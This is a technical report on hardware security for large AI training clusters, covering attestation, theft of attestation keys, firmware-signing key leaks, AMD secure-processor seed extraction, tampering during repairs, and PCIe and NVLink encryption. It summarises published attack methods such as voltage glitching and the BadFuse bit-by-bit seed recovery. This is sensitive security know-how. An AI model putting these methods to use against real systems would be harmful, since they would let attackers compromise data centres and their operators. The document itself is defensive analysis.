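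An operator could request attestation from more components with the hardware already available. *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (nmelo, 2026), a personal blog post, proposes withholding passwords and keys from a server until its DPU has attested. The checks are unlikely to take long. At the 66 milliseconds that researchers measured for SPDM's certificate-based start-up, checking 40 parts one after another would take under three seconds, though slow management buses would lengthen this. Maintaining the list of correct hashes is more work, because for a DGX B200 the operator would need values from up to nine companies and would have to update them with every firmware release.

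Flawed firmware is the hardest to address through attestation, because the report is accurate even though the machine is vulnerable. SPDM does make patching easier to enforce. Once AMI or Supermicro issues a fix, the operator can remove the old version's hash from the list, and every server still running that version will fail the next check. Until someone discovers the flaw, however, the operator's policy requires the vulnerable version.

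## Attestation keys compromised in the factory or the field

Wider SPDM support would give more parts a key, and each key would have to stay secret for as long as the part is in use. Anyone who obtains a copy of a key can sign known-good values from anywhere and pass every check.

### From generation to revocation

| Step | What normally happens | Who could copy or weaken the key |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The chip picks a random secret, or a factory machine picks one and injects it | With injection, anyone who can reach the machine or its records; on the chip, anyone who designed or altered the random number generator |
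| Fusing | Equipment burns the secret into fuses, tiny circuit elements that can change only once | Anyone who controls the equipment, if the secret passes through it |
| Certification | The manufacturer signs a certificate for the chip's public key | Anyone who can send false keys to the signing service |
| Use | The chip derives its attestation key and signs reports | Anyone who extracts a secret with an electrical fault, a firmware flaw or a memory interposer |
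| Revocation | The manufacturer or operator declares the key untrustworthy | Anyone who already has a copy can keep using it until this happens |

Injection makes theft easier because the secrets of many chips pass through one place. If each secret is 32 bytes, the secrets for 100,000 GPUs take up 3.2 megabytes, small enough to email. Copying them does not alter the chips, so inspecting the chips later would not reveal the theft.

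An attacker who controls a certification station can generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and have the station submit the public key as if it came from a new chip, without knowing any chip's secret. Manufacturers usually keep the certificate authority's private key in guarded hardware, but that hardware signs what the station sends. Comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips made could expose extra certificates. An insider might avoid detection by using the records of chips that failed testing and never shipped.

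Tampering with a chip before provisioning needs no theft at all, because the station checks the public key and not the transistors.

An attacker can also get a false key certified in the field. A TPM can create new attestation keys, and a certificate authority certifies them after checking that they belong to a genuine TPM. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, a bulletin from August 2026, describes a flaw in widely shared TPM code that could let an attacker with administrator rights get a certificate for a falsified key. AMD lists many desktop and laptop processors and a few small server models as affected, but none of the larger EPYC processors common in GPU servers. It has released fixes, which computer makers have to pass on to their customers.

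### The SIM keys

The best-documented state operation against a supply of keys targeted phone SIM cards. A SIM card and its mobile operator share a secret key for setting up call encryption, so the card's maker has to send the operator a copy of every key. *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy about targeting* (Mok, 2015) summarizes a report by The Intercept that American and British spy agencies had hacked Gemalto, the world's largest SIM maker, in 2010 and 2011. According to Softpedia, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, claimed in a 2010 slide that it had planted malware on several of Gemalto's machines and believed it had the entire network.

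Six days after the report, Gemalto (2015) conceded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened", but said the intruders had breached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. On its reading of the documents, the agencies wanted to intercept keys in transit between suppliers and mobile operators, and by 2010 Gemalto already had a secure transfer system with most of its customers. The Next Web (2015) quotes Gemalto's statement that it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including a Somali carrier that had reportedly lost 300,000 keys.

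If that is correct, the Somali keys came from another supplier, but the agencies could still have stolen them. Gemalto had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers, and six days is a short time to reconstruct intrusions from four or five years earlier, so the scale of the theft remains uncertain. The documents and Gemalto's reply are still good evidence that states try to steal keys in bulk, and that they may find emails and file transfers easier to attack than chips.

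Attestation has an advantage over SIM cards because the verifier needs only the public key, so if the chip generates its own private key, no one has to send a copy anywhere. The factory loses this advantage if it generates the key outside the chip and injects it, at least until it has erased every outside copy.

### Faulty primes in Infineon's chips

Generating the key on the chip is safe only if the key-generation code is sound. In October 2017, Matúš Nemec and colleagues published *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, which described a flaw, later known as ROCA, in RSA key-generation code from the German chipmaker Infineon. An RSA public key contains the product N = p·q of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can calculate the private key.

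The code saved time by choosing primes of the form

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of the first several small primes, and only k and a are random. For a 2,048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes. Each secret prime then has 1,024 bits but only about 300 bits of randomness.

A small example shows how restrictive this is. Let M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A large prime divided by 210 can leave 48 different remainders. Dividing 65537 by 210 leaves 17, and the powers of 17 leave only 12 different remainders, so Infineon's formula allows only 12 of the 48. When M is the product of 126 small primes, the allowed fraction is extremely small.

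The product N has the same pattern, because

N mod M = 65537ᵃ⁺ᵇ mod M

where b is the exponent for q. Anyone can therefore recognize a faulty key from its public half in a fraction of a second. Factoring it takes longer. A method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith finds p quickly once someone knows about half of its bits. The researchers guessed values of a to get this partial knowledge, and replaced M with a smaller number so that there were fewer guesses to try. They estimated a maximum cost of roughly $80 in rented computing time for a 1,024-bit key and $40,000 for a 2,048-bit one.

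The flaw had existed since at least 2012, in chips that had passed independent security certification. It affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, as well as Infineon TPMs in computers from several large manufacturers. If one of these TPMs had generated an RSA attestation key, an attacker could have calculated the private key from the certificate without touching the machine, at a cost of $40,000, which a state could easily afford.

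Owners of devices with the ROCA flaw had to install new firmware and then replace their keys, since the update could not repair existing ones. A new AI cluster should be safe from ROCA because the fix is old and many newer devices use elliptic-curve keys. But the flaw shows the limits of the Open Compute Project's advice to generate secrets on the chip. The flawed keys were generated on the chip and never left it, but keys injected from a sound generator would have been safer. ROCA was also unusually easy to check for because it left a pattern in the public keys. The altered random number generator that Becker and colleagues designed would leave no such pattern.

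### Leaked firmware-signing keys

Two well-known leaks involved firmware-signing keys rather than attestation keys. A manufacturer uses a firmware-signing key to approve code for many machines, while an attestation key belongs to one chip. A thief with a firmware-signing key cannot imitate a chip, but can make machines accept altered firmware as official. Attestation may still detect the alteration because the firmware's hash changes.

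In spring 2023 a ransomware group stole data from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, and published it. Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products in the data, and Intel Boot Guard keys for more than 100. Boot Guard checks the first part of the boot firmware before the main processor runs it. Binarly (2025) explains in conference slides that devices are still vulnerable years later because fuses in each machine hold an unchangeable hash tied to the Boot Guard key. The affected products will therefore stay exposed until their owners retire them.

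The Boot Guard leak can also weaken attestation indirectly. On some machines, the first part of the boot firmware takes the first measurement, so an altered version with a valid signature could report the genuine version's hash. If Boot Guard measures this firmware itself before running it, the TPM records the change.

PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024, concerned the platform key, the master key for Secure Boot. Whoever holds its private half can change which code a machine may start. AMI and other firmware suppliers had given manufacturers test keys, most with names such as "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", and many manufacturers shipped products with the test keys still in place. Binarly found untrusted keys in more than 10% of the firmware images in its collection, the oldest from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. Its list of affected devices had almost 900 entries.

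Binarly then let the public upload firmware for checking. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that 791 of 10,095 images, about 8%, contained a test key. The most common key, found in 230 images, was one whose private half someone had accidentally published on GitHub. The affected machines included enterprise servers, cash machines and voting machines. Candid.Technology gives a revised total of 972 device models. People are more likely to check firmware they are worried about, so the uploads are not a random sample.

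Unlike a Boot Guard hash, a platform key can change after delivery. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to software flaws, recommends firmware updates and links to a tool that replaces the test keys. There appears to be no public count of machines that still use a test key. An operator can check their servers through attestation, because the value in register 7 of the TPM depends on the platform key. But if the operator recorded the known-good value while the test key was installed, servers that still have that key will pass the check.

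### A voltage glitch in AMD's secure processor

Researchers have also extracted attestation secrets directly from server processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes AMD's secure processor, a small ARM controller on the same die as the main cores. It starts before those cores, runs its own firmware and holds the keys that the rest of SEV-SNP depends on.

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked this controller with a voltage glitch, a brief drop in supply voltage that makes a chip miscalculate. When the secure processor starts, its permanent code loads a public key from SPI flash and compares the key's hash with a built-in value. The researchers timed the glitch to disrupt this comparison. If the glitch worked, the secure processor accepted their key and ran firmware they had signed.

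On a third-generation EPYC processor, the attack's best settings worked in only 6 of 4,653 attempts. But each attempt took about three seconds and a small controller repeated them automatically, so the average wait for a success was under an hour. Preparation took less than four hours and the main equipment cost about $42, though someone had to open the server and attach wires to its board. The attack worked on all three generations of EPYC then on the market. As proof, the researchers published signatures of their paper's title that anyone could check against AMD's public keys.

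An attacker can do this with any suitable processor, including one bought second-hand, without access to the victim's server. If the verifier accepts only listed chips, as TEE Anchor proposes, the attacker needs one of those chips.

AMD's early SEV processors had one permanent attestation key each, and nobody could revoke it. SEV-SNP introduced keys that change with the firmware's security version. In simplified form, firmware with version v receives the secret

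S_v = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(S)

where S is the chip's fused root seed and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function H. Version 3 gets the seed after 252 hashes, and version 4 gets it after 251. Someone who steals version 3's secret can hash it again to get version 2's, but would have to reverse the hash to get version 4's. AMD can therefore respond to a leak by raising the version, and customers can reject reports from older ones.

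Buhren and Krachenfels defeated this by labelling their own firmware as version 255. The chip applies no hashes for that version, so their firmware received the root material itself, and they could calculate a valid key for every version. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

### The same seed by software alone

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* obtained this seed from a third-generation EPYC processor (Milan) without opening the server. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and a way to rewrite its SPI flash, which the BMC can provide. A dishonest cloud operator has both, and an intruder who takes over the host and its BMC through firmware flaws might too.

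The attack has two stages. The first, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the secure processor by exploiting a mistake in how Milan checks encrypted firmware. AMD's signature covered the encrypted file and not the code inside, so the researchers could change the decryption key, and with it the decrypted code, and the file would still pass the check. Nearly every wrong key produces gibberish, but the researchers needed to control only the first 32-bit instruction, which sent the secure processor to their own code. Finding a key that produces the right instruction takes about 2³² guesses, or a few minutes of computing. The method depends on a secret that is identical in all Milan processors, so extracting it from one is enough.

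MilanLaunchy works only with old firmware, which receives the secret for an old version. To get the root seed, the researchers added an attack they call BadFuse. AMD had prevented firmware from reading the seed's fuses after startup, but not from burning them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The researchers burned one bit of the seed, restarted the server and looked at the key it derived:

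key changed ⇒ the bit was 0
key unchanged ⇒ the bit was already 1

Doing this for all 256 bits reveals the whole seed and takes about 13 hours if each restart takes three minutes. It also leaves every bit at 1, so the processor can no longer derive its certified key from its fuses. The owner of a hijacked server might notice this, but an attacker who bought the processor has lost only one chip. The researchers also describe a method that leaves the seed intact. The attacker burns the hash of their own public key into spare fuses, and the secure processor then accepts their firmware as version 255.

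An attacker who controls the flash can put back firmware from before the 2021 MilanLaunchy fix, and Milan's permanent startup code does not prevent it. AMD designed the versioned keys to make such a downgrade harmless, but they no longer do so once someone has the root seed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) overlooks this problem when it calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that does not work on firmware released since the fix. So does AMD's separate reply about BadFuse, which, according to the paper, said that its internal expert saw no need for action because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy.

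Newer EPYC generations also check a hash of the decrypted code, which blocks MilanLaunchy. The researchers tested only Milan, so it is unclear whether BadFuse would work on later processors if an attacker found another way to run code there. There may be other ways, since one of the researchers also reported a physical attack that could run code on the secure processors of the third to fifth generations. AMD has issued fixes for that attack.

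### What revocation can repair

Before a verifier can reject a stolen key, someone has to discover the theft, work out which chips it affects and publish the chips' identities or a new minimum version. The verifier then has to fetch and enforce this information. AMD (2026) publishes bulletins that pair firmware fixes with the version values an attestation report should contain, but these can be easy to misapply. In the Milan update against the physical attack just mentioned, AMD left the bootloader's version number unchanged and pointed customers to a separate bit in the platform information. A verifier that checks only the bootloader version cannot tell a fixed server from an unfixed one.

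A silent theft may never reach the first of these steps, because the original chip keeps working and the thief's signatures are as valid as the chip's own. Verifiers could record when and from which network address each report arrives, which might reveal the same chip identity in two places at once. They would have to share these records, though, because a thief can avoid customers who deal with the original chip. If the thief owns the original chip and leaves it switched off, there is no conflict to find. The Gemalto operation became public years later, and only because the whistleblower Edward Snowden had leaked documents about it, as DW's *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack* (2015) recounts.

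Revocation can also be very expensive. If someone copies a factory's key database, the manufacturer has to revoke the keys of every chip in it, because verifiers cannot distinguish the genuine chips from impostors using the copied keys. The owner of 100,000 affected GPUs might then have to choose between shutting down a cluster and continuing to trust keys that a foreign intelligence service may hold.

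Key rotation, the regular replacement of keys, locks out a thief who cannot calculate the new ones. A DICE device gets a new key with every firmware update, which locks out someone who stole only the old key. But someone who has the device secret can calculate the new key as soon as the manufacturer releases the update.

| Compromise | Does on-chip generation help? | Does rotation help? | What revocation requires |
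|---|---|---|---|
| Copied database of injected secrets | Yes, it removes the database | No, if new keys derive from the same secrets | Rejecting every chip in the database |
| Certificates for false keys | No | No | Finding the false certificates among the real ones |
| Weak generator, as in ROCA | No, the chip itself makes the weak key | Only after a fix to the generator | Recognizing weak keys, which was easy for ROCA |
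| Stolen attestation key | No | Yes | Knowing which key or version leaked |
| Stolen root seed | No | No | Rejecting that chip permanently |

A better repair for injected secrets would be to have the chip generate a new root secret after delivery, which the operator then certifies. Anyone who had copied the factory's secret would be unable to calculate the new one. AMD's fused seed does not allow this, and the operator would still need to know that the chip being certified was genuine. The factory's certificate is the usual evidence, but a thief with the old key could present the same certificate, so the operator would have to have the chip in hand when replacing the secret. Even then, a hardware Trojan could read the new secret as easily as the old one.

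## Parts swapped during repair and return

An operator who checks every chip on delivery must also check every replacement. Technicians fit replacements for as long as a cluster runs, so an attacker who missed the original shipment gets more chances. Like an intercepted shipment, a replacement has a known recipient.

### How often parts fail

Operators know how many parts they swap. Meta, for example, tracks a "hardware-swap rate" for its GPUs, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Outsiders mostly have to estimate the number of swaps from failure counts.

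One of the first public counts comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). While training its largest model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The six categories that concern GPUs, such as faulty GPU memory, add up to 268. The yearly failure rate per GPU is therefore

268 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 11%.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 11,000 such failures a year, or 30 a day. If every failure led to one replacement, it would have about 11,000 swaps a year, but that estimate is probably too high.

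Newer figures vary widely. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The paper also reports one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times the smaller job's rate per GPU. The two figures may count different events, or the larger cluster may have been less reliable. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of the newer B200 GPUs.

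*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports actual replacements, though on a small, old system. Its operators ran 128 second-hand V100 GPUs for a year and had 58 incidents, but replaced only five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

| Data | What it counts | Scaled to 100,000 GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | GPU failures | 11,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | Hardware interruptions | 8,200, at eight GPUs per server |
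| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | All failures | 29,000 |
| Lablup | All failures, including slowdowns | 22,000 |
| *DumpsterCluster* | Replaced parts of any kind | 6,300 |

Many failures need no new part. *Leto* (2026) cites a ByteDance study in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which it resolved 73%. If those shares applied to the 11,000 failures from the Llama 3 data, roughly 3,000 to 8,500 failures a year would remain that might require a swap. Some of those would need only a reset, and one bad machine can cause many failures. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers.

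IBM's hardware failure rate suggests a similar range. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a rate of 2–5% per month, with many failures requiring vendor repair. If IBM was counting servers, a cluster of 12,500 would have 3,000 to 7,500 failures a year. Several thousand swaps a year is therefore a reasonable guess, but the number could change quickly. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that the failure rate on one Meta research cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year.

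### From the rack to the depot and back

When a GPU fails, other parts may leave the rack with it. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), each removable compute tray in Nvidia's NVL72 racks holds four GPUs, two CPUs and four network cards. If the operator sends the whole tray for repair, nine working chips with their own keys may go with the faulty one.

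*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google diagnoses such faults. Monitoring software takes the machine offline for many hours of stress tests. Another program then identifies which of more than 100 replaceable units is faulty and gives a technician instructions. The machine goes through the tests again, and the cycle repeats until it passes or goes to an expert. These tests check whether the machine is healthy, so a tampered part that works properly would pass.

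Public information about the next steps is scarce. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry*, a set of unsigned research notes based partly on an interview, describes how Nvidia support teams make a first diagnosis and check whether the customer is entitled to service. The other steps below are based on common practice in the electronics industry, and contracts differ.

| Step | Who handles the tray | Likely identity check |
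|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Operator's software and staff | Attestation, if the operator requests it |
| Removal | Operator's technician or a contractor | Serial number |
| Shipping and depot | Courier, then the vendor or server builder | Serial number, to confirm the warranty |
| Refurbishment | Repair staff, perhaps at a subcontractor | Depends on the vendor |
| Spare stock | Warehouse staff | Serial number or only the model number |
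| Reinstallation | Operator's technician or a contractor | Attestation, if the operator requests it |

Several organizations may therefore handle the tray between two cryptographic checks. The refurbished tray may also go to a different customer. A hostile customer could tamper with a tray, report it as faulty and send it back, but could not easily choose who received it next.

Operators can keep a history of each part. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) uses installation, failure and removal records, linked by serial number, for GPUs in 14,344 positions. The records show that the operator moved some GPUs to fill gaps elsewhere. Such a history helps an investigator who already suspects a part. However, it depends on serial numbers that someone could copy, and it does not cover what happened inside a depot.

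### New, returning and missing identities

The simplest case is a replacement with a new, valid identity, which the operator adds to the inventory without knowing who has handled the part. Someone at the depot could have attached an implant or extracted a key, as Buhren and Krachenfels did with AMD's secure processor. The operator can ask the vendor for a separate, signed record of what it dispatched, and apply the rule

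enroll ⇔ the certificate is valid ∧ the identity is in the dispatch record.

This exposes a thief who swaps the tray for another genuine one in transit, but not someone who opens the original tray and adds an implant.

Sometimes the vendor repairs the customer's own tray and returns it. Even if someone has added an implant, every key still matches the inventory, and an operator could easily mistake this for proof that nothing else has changed. A tray that has left the building needs as much scrutiny as a new one.

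The same thing can happen without the tray leaving the room. Wen and colleagues note that removing a part and plugging it back in may fix many failures. This repair gives a technician a legitimate reason to open the server and handle its connectors, and it leaves the inventory unchanged.

Cables, power supplies and memory modules have no identity to check, so the only record of an exchanged cable may be a repair ticket. BadRAM's altered memory module and the NSA's bugged USB plug were both parts of this kind. Some of these parts fail often. Optical modules accounted for 36 hardware failures, or 19%, in the pretraining of TeleChat2, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). Main memory fails less often and caused only two of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 data, but even that rate would mean about 80 failures a year in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

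### The phone screens in *Shattered Trust*

In *Shattered Trust*, Shwartz, Cohen and colleagues (2017) tested what a single malicious replacement part can do to an otherwise genuine device. They assumed that the repair technician was honest and only installed the part. They targeted a Huawei Nexus 6P phone running its standard software. The phone's touchscreen controller reports touches to the processor over I²C, the type of slow bus that servers use for management. The phone's software treated this controller as trustworthy.

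The researchers wired a cheap microcontroller into the connection between the screen and the phone. It could record the owner's touches and send about 60 false ones per second. With the display dark, it installed an app in 21 seconds, and took a photo and emailed it in 14. When the owner typed a web address, it substituted a phishing address in under a second. None of these attacks required a software flaw.

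Taking full control of the phone required a flaw in its software. As the phone started, the microcontroller sent a false description of the screen's functions, which later made the phone read more data than it had room for. This let the researchers change the core of the operating system, and an app they had installed earlier then took control. The attack took 65 seconds. Google classed the flaw as critical. On an LG tablet with a different touch controller, the team caused a crash but did not complete the attack.

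Shwartz and colleagues argued that a factory could easily fit such a chip into a screen, but they tested theirs on external wires. They estimated that 400 million phones had replacement screens, which indicates the opportunity for attacks, not how many occurred.

The results apply only partly to servers, which the researchers did not test. A touchscreen can enter commands as if it were the owner, but a power supply cannot. If a malicious power supply sent only normal messages, it could report false readings or cut the power. To take over the BMC, it would need a flaw in the software that reads those messages. Such flaws are plausible, because the BMCs in Moore's study also accept any device on the management bus as genuine. The assumption about the technician applies fully to servers, because the operator's own staff install the part and the attacker does not have to bribe anyone or break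 in.

One proposed defense is a small firewall chip on the phone's main board that would check messages from the screen and stay in place when someone replaces the screen. Intel's PFR already filters some traffic on server management buses. However, a filter cannot block false messages that look normal.

### Contractors and neighbors in shared data centers

Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, published in the online law and national security publication Lawfare, that hardware tampering is much easier in shared data centers, where several companies rent racks in the same building. They say such sites make up more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They write that short-term local contractors often do the repairs and swap servers "constantly". They think a contractor or neighboring tenant with regular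 access could get past door locks and cameras and replace a basic component with an altered one.

The article argues that there is an opportunity to tamper with servers this way, but it cites no case of anyone doing so and no figures on how often contractors do repairs. Its opening example is a Chinese-owned facility near a missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024 because they feared surveillance.

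Other tenants are less of a concern for the largest training clusters. Salpekar and colleagues note that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs must span several buildings, so its owner can probably keep other tenants out. But developers also copy a model's weights to smaller clusters that answer users' requests, and some of these may be in rented space.

Contractors could be a risk in either setting, because even a developer that trusts its own staff may not know who opens its machines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system in which most server failures were power faults that the provider fixed. Five organizations helped run the cluster that Lablup studied.

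Shah and Feldman recommend security standards for building access, staff screening and the vetting of incoming hardware. They acknowledge that US regulators have few powers over data centers abroad.

### What service controls cost

| Control | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No returns of sensitive parts | Theft of keys and data at a depot; an original coming back with an implant | A tampered replacement |
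| Destruction on site | Theft of a failed part from storage or scrap | A tampered replacement |
| Two-person work | Tampering by one dishonest technician | A tampered part that both people trust |
| Attestation and inspection after each repair | Wrong identities, altered firmware, some implants | Whatever neither check can detect |
| Quarantined spares | A part prepared in response to a particular failure | Tampering before the spares arrived |

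Keeping failed parts is expensive because the operator may lose the warranty replacement. If the operator of a 100,000-GPU cluster had to replace 3,000 to 8,500 GPUs a year at full price, it would pay 3% to 8.5% of the GPUs' original cost annually. The cost could be up to four times higher if each faulty GPU meant discarding a whole NVL72 tray. As a compromise, the operator can keep only drives, BMC boards and other parts that store data or passwords. A GPU's memory loses its contents without power, but its keys remain, so the operator should at least delete the identity of every part that leaves.

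An operator that keeps failed parts can destroy them for little extra cost, but then the vendor cannot find out why a part failed, and investigators cannot examine it for an implant. The operator could store parts with unexplained faults for a while before destroying them.

Assigning two people to each repair is cheap by comparison. At 30 two-hour repairs a day, the second person adds 60 hours of daily labor, or about eight more technicians. The two should work for different employers if possible, since an attacker could place both through the same contractor.

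Attesting a repaired machine again adds only seconds to the hours of tests it has to go through anyway. Inspection is slower, which conflicts with the pressure to repair machines quickly, and how much it can find depends on the type of tampering. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) points out that one failed GPU can affect a group of 72. Spare machines ease this pressure by taking over while staff inspect the repaired one.

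Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that a large system needs 5–20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures, which costs more than $1 million a month in their example. Those spares are ready to run, and a sealed stock of replacement parts would be an additional expense. An extra 5% of GPUs bought with the original order would last about five and a half months if the operator replaced 11% of its GPUs a year, or 20 months if it replaced 3%.

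Quarantine is much more affordable for cables, power supplies and memory modules, and it matters more for these parts because they cannot attest. An operator could buy several years' supply at the start, store it under guard and pick each replacement at random. An attacker could then no longer respond to a failed cable by sending a tampered one.

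## Link and memory encryption as a defense against interposers

Encryption makes it less important to know whether a replacement cable or memory module has been tampered with. If the chips at both ends encrypt their traffic, a tampered part between them handles only ciphertext, and the operator can limit the damage without finding the tampering. But encryption alone only hides data, which is one of three properties a fully protected link needs.

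| Property | What it means | What an interposer can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only the two ends can read the data | Copy passwords or model weights as they pass |
| Integrity | The receiver detects any change | Corrupt data, even without being able to read it |
| Freshness | The receiver gets the latest version, in the right order | Send an old copy, which was valid when it was made |

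Protecting a link is easier than protecting memory, because a link has a chip at each end that can hold a key and count messages.

### PCIe encryption step by step

PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the packets between two PCIe ports. The host first authenticates the device with SPDM and sets up an encrypted session. Through this session it delivers the IDE keys, with a separate key for each direction. Both ends load the keys into their PCIe hardware and set their packet counters to the same starting value. For packet number i, the sender then calculates, in simplified form,

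(ciphertext, tag) = AES-GCM(K, i, header, data)

where K is the key and AES-GCM is a standard method that encrypts and authenticates in one operation. The tag is a checksum that nobody can calculate without the key. It also covers the header, which normally stays readable so that switches can route the packet.

The receiver keeps its own packet count, i. If an interposer records packet 41 and sends it again in place of packet 42, the receiver checks the tag with i = 42, finds a mismatch and stops trusting the connection. A changed packet also fails the tag check, with the same result.

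The counter also makes identical data look different each time. If a sender ever used the same number twice with one key, an eavesdropper could combine the two ciphertexts and get

ciphertext₁ ⊕ ciphertext₂ = data₁ ⊕ data₂

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit. The hardware must therefore change the key before the counter runs out.

The PCIe layer below IDE detects packets garbled by ordinary transmission errors and requests them again before IDE checks their tags. Electrical noise is therefore unlikely to be the cause of a failed tag check, and an operator should investigate the failure as a sign of tampering or a faulty part.

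IDE can protect traffic on a single hop or along the whole route between processor and device. With single-hop protection, each PCIe switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again, so a switch with malicious firmware can read everything. Protecting the whole route partly makes up for the missing attestation of switches and retimers, because the switch receives only ciphertext.

### Connecting a GPU to a protected virtual machine

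IDE secures the link, while the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls which virtual machine may use the device. Host software assigns the device to a protected virtual machine and locks the device's settings. The virtual machine then checks the device's certificate, measurements and locked settings. If it accepts them, the processor lets the device read and write the virtual machine's private memory. If the host later changes a locked setting, the device enters an error state and stops handling protected data.

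*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes an older method that many systems still use. The GPU's driver runs inside the virtual machine and agrees on a session key with the GPU's firmware. The driver encrypts data with AES-GCM and places it in a "bounce buffer", a region of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. The same kind of counter blocks replays, but the extra copying takes time.

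TDISP and IDE remove the bounce buffer. The processor and GPU must both support them, and any PCIe switch in between must let IDE traffic through. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described this approach as a future option for NVIDIA's Blackwell B100 and B200 GPUs.

### The December 2025 flaws

The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes three flaws in IDE. Four Intel employees discovered them (The Hacker News, 2025). The flaws let a receiver accept genuine packets at the wrong time, but they do not reveal any keys.

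The first, CVE-2025-9612, is a missing check that lets an attacker reorder packets. For example, a device might write results to memory and then answer a status query with "done". If the answer arrives before the write, the processor reads old results.

The second, CVE-2025-9613, concerns read requests that time out. Each request has a short label, and the reply carries the same one. If a request times out and the port reuses its label, an attacker may be able to make the port accept incorrect data as the reply to the new request.

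The third, CVE-2025-9614, arises when a device moves from one protected workload to another. A leftover write from the old workload may take effect in the new one, according to the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-9614*, 2025).

AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* gives the first flaw a severity score of 1.8 out of 10, while INCIBE lists 6.5 for the third on an older version of the scale. AMD's score is low partly because of how much access the attacker needs. That offers little reassurance here, because IDE is meant to stop attackers who have physical access to the link.

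PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, issued a correction to the specification and a draft change that will become part of versions 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can also apply the change to PCIe 5 systems. Owners have to install firmware updates from their suppliers, and the operating system may not detect the problem. The CERT Coordination Center lists Intel and AMD products as affected and NVIDIA's as unaffected. An unaffected GPU may still be at risk if it exchanges data with an affected processor, because the processor's port could accept stale packets.

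### NVLink encryption

GPUs exchange most of their data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, so encrypting PCIe alone leaves much of a model's traffic readable. A customer can put eight Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, in one protected virtual machine, but the NVLink traffic between them stays in plaintext. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has dedicated encryption hardware that runs at nearly the full speed of the link. Software support came after the hardware, and one user in the thread who started a protected virtual machine with eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear at all.

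Software for encrypting the links between GPUs now exists. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs on the HGX B200 and B300 boards. For the newer Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one protected domain that covers the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and the connections between them.

| Connection | Hopper | Blackwell (HGX) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
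|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Plaintext | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Inside the protected domain, up to 72 GPUs |
| GPU to its own memory | Plaintext | Plaintext | NVIDIA claims protection but does not specify encryption |

These protections apply only when the operator turns on confidential computing. In NVIDIA's own tests, language models ran at up to 98% of their normal speed in this mode. Workloads that send many small jobs to the GPU, or move a lot of data between the processor and GPU, slow down more.

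NVLink also covers only a small part of a frontier cluster. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills about 1,400 racks of 72 GPUs each. The network between the racks needs its own encryption, for example in the network cards.

### Why memory is harder to protect

A memory module has no key and cannot count messages. It returns whatever is in a cell, perhaps hours after the processor wrote it, so the processor has to do all the checking. One counter is enough for a stream of packets, but memory needs a separate version number for each block. A terabyte contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks, so seven-byte version numbers would take up 120 gigabytes, far too much to store inside the processor.

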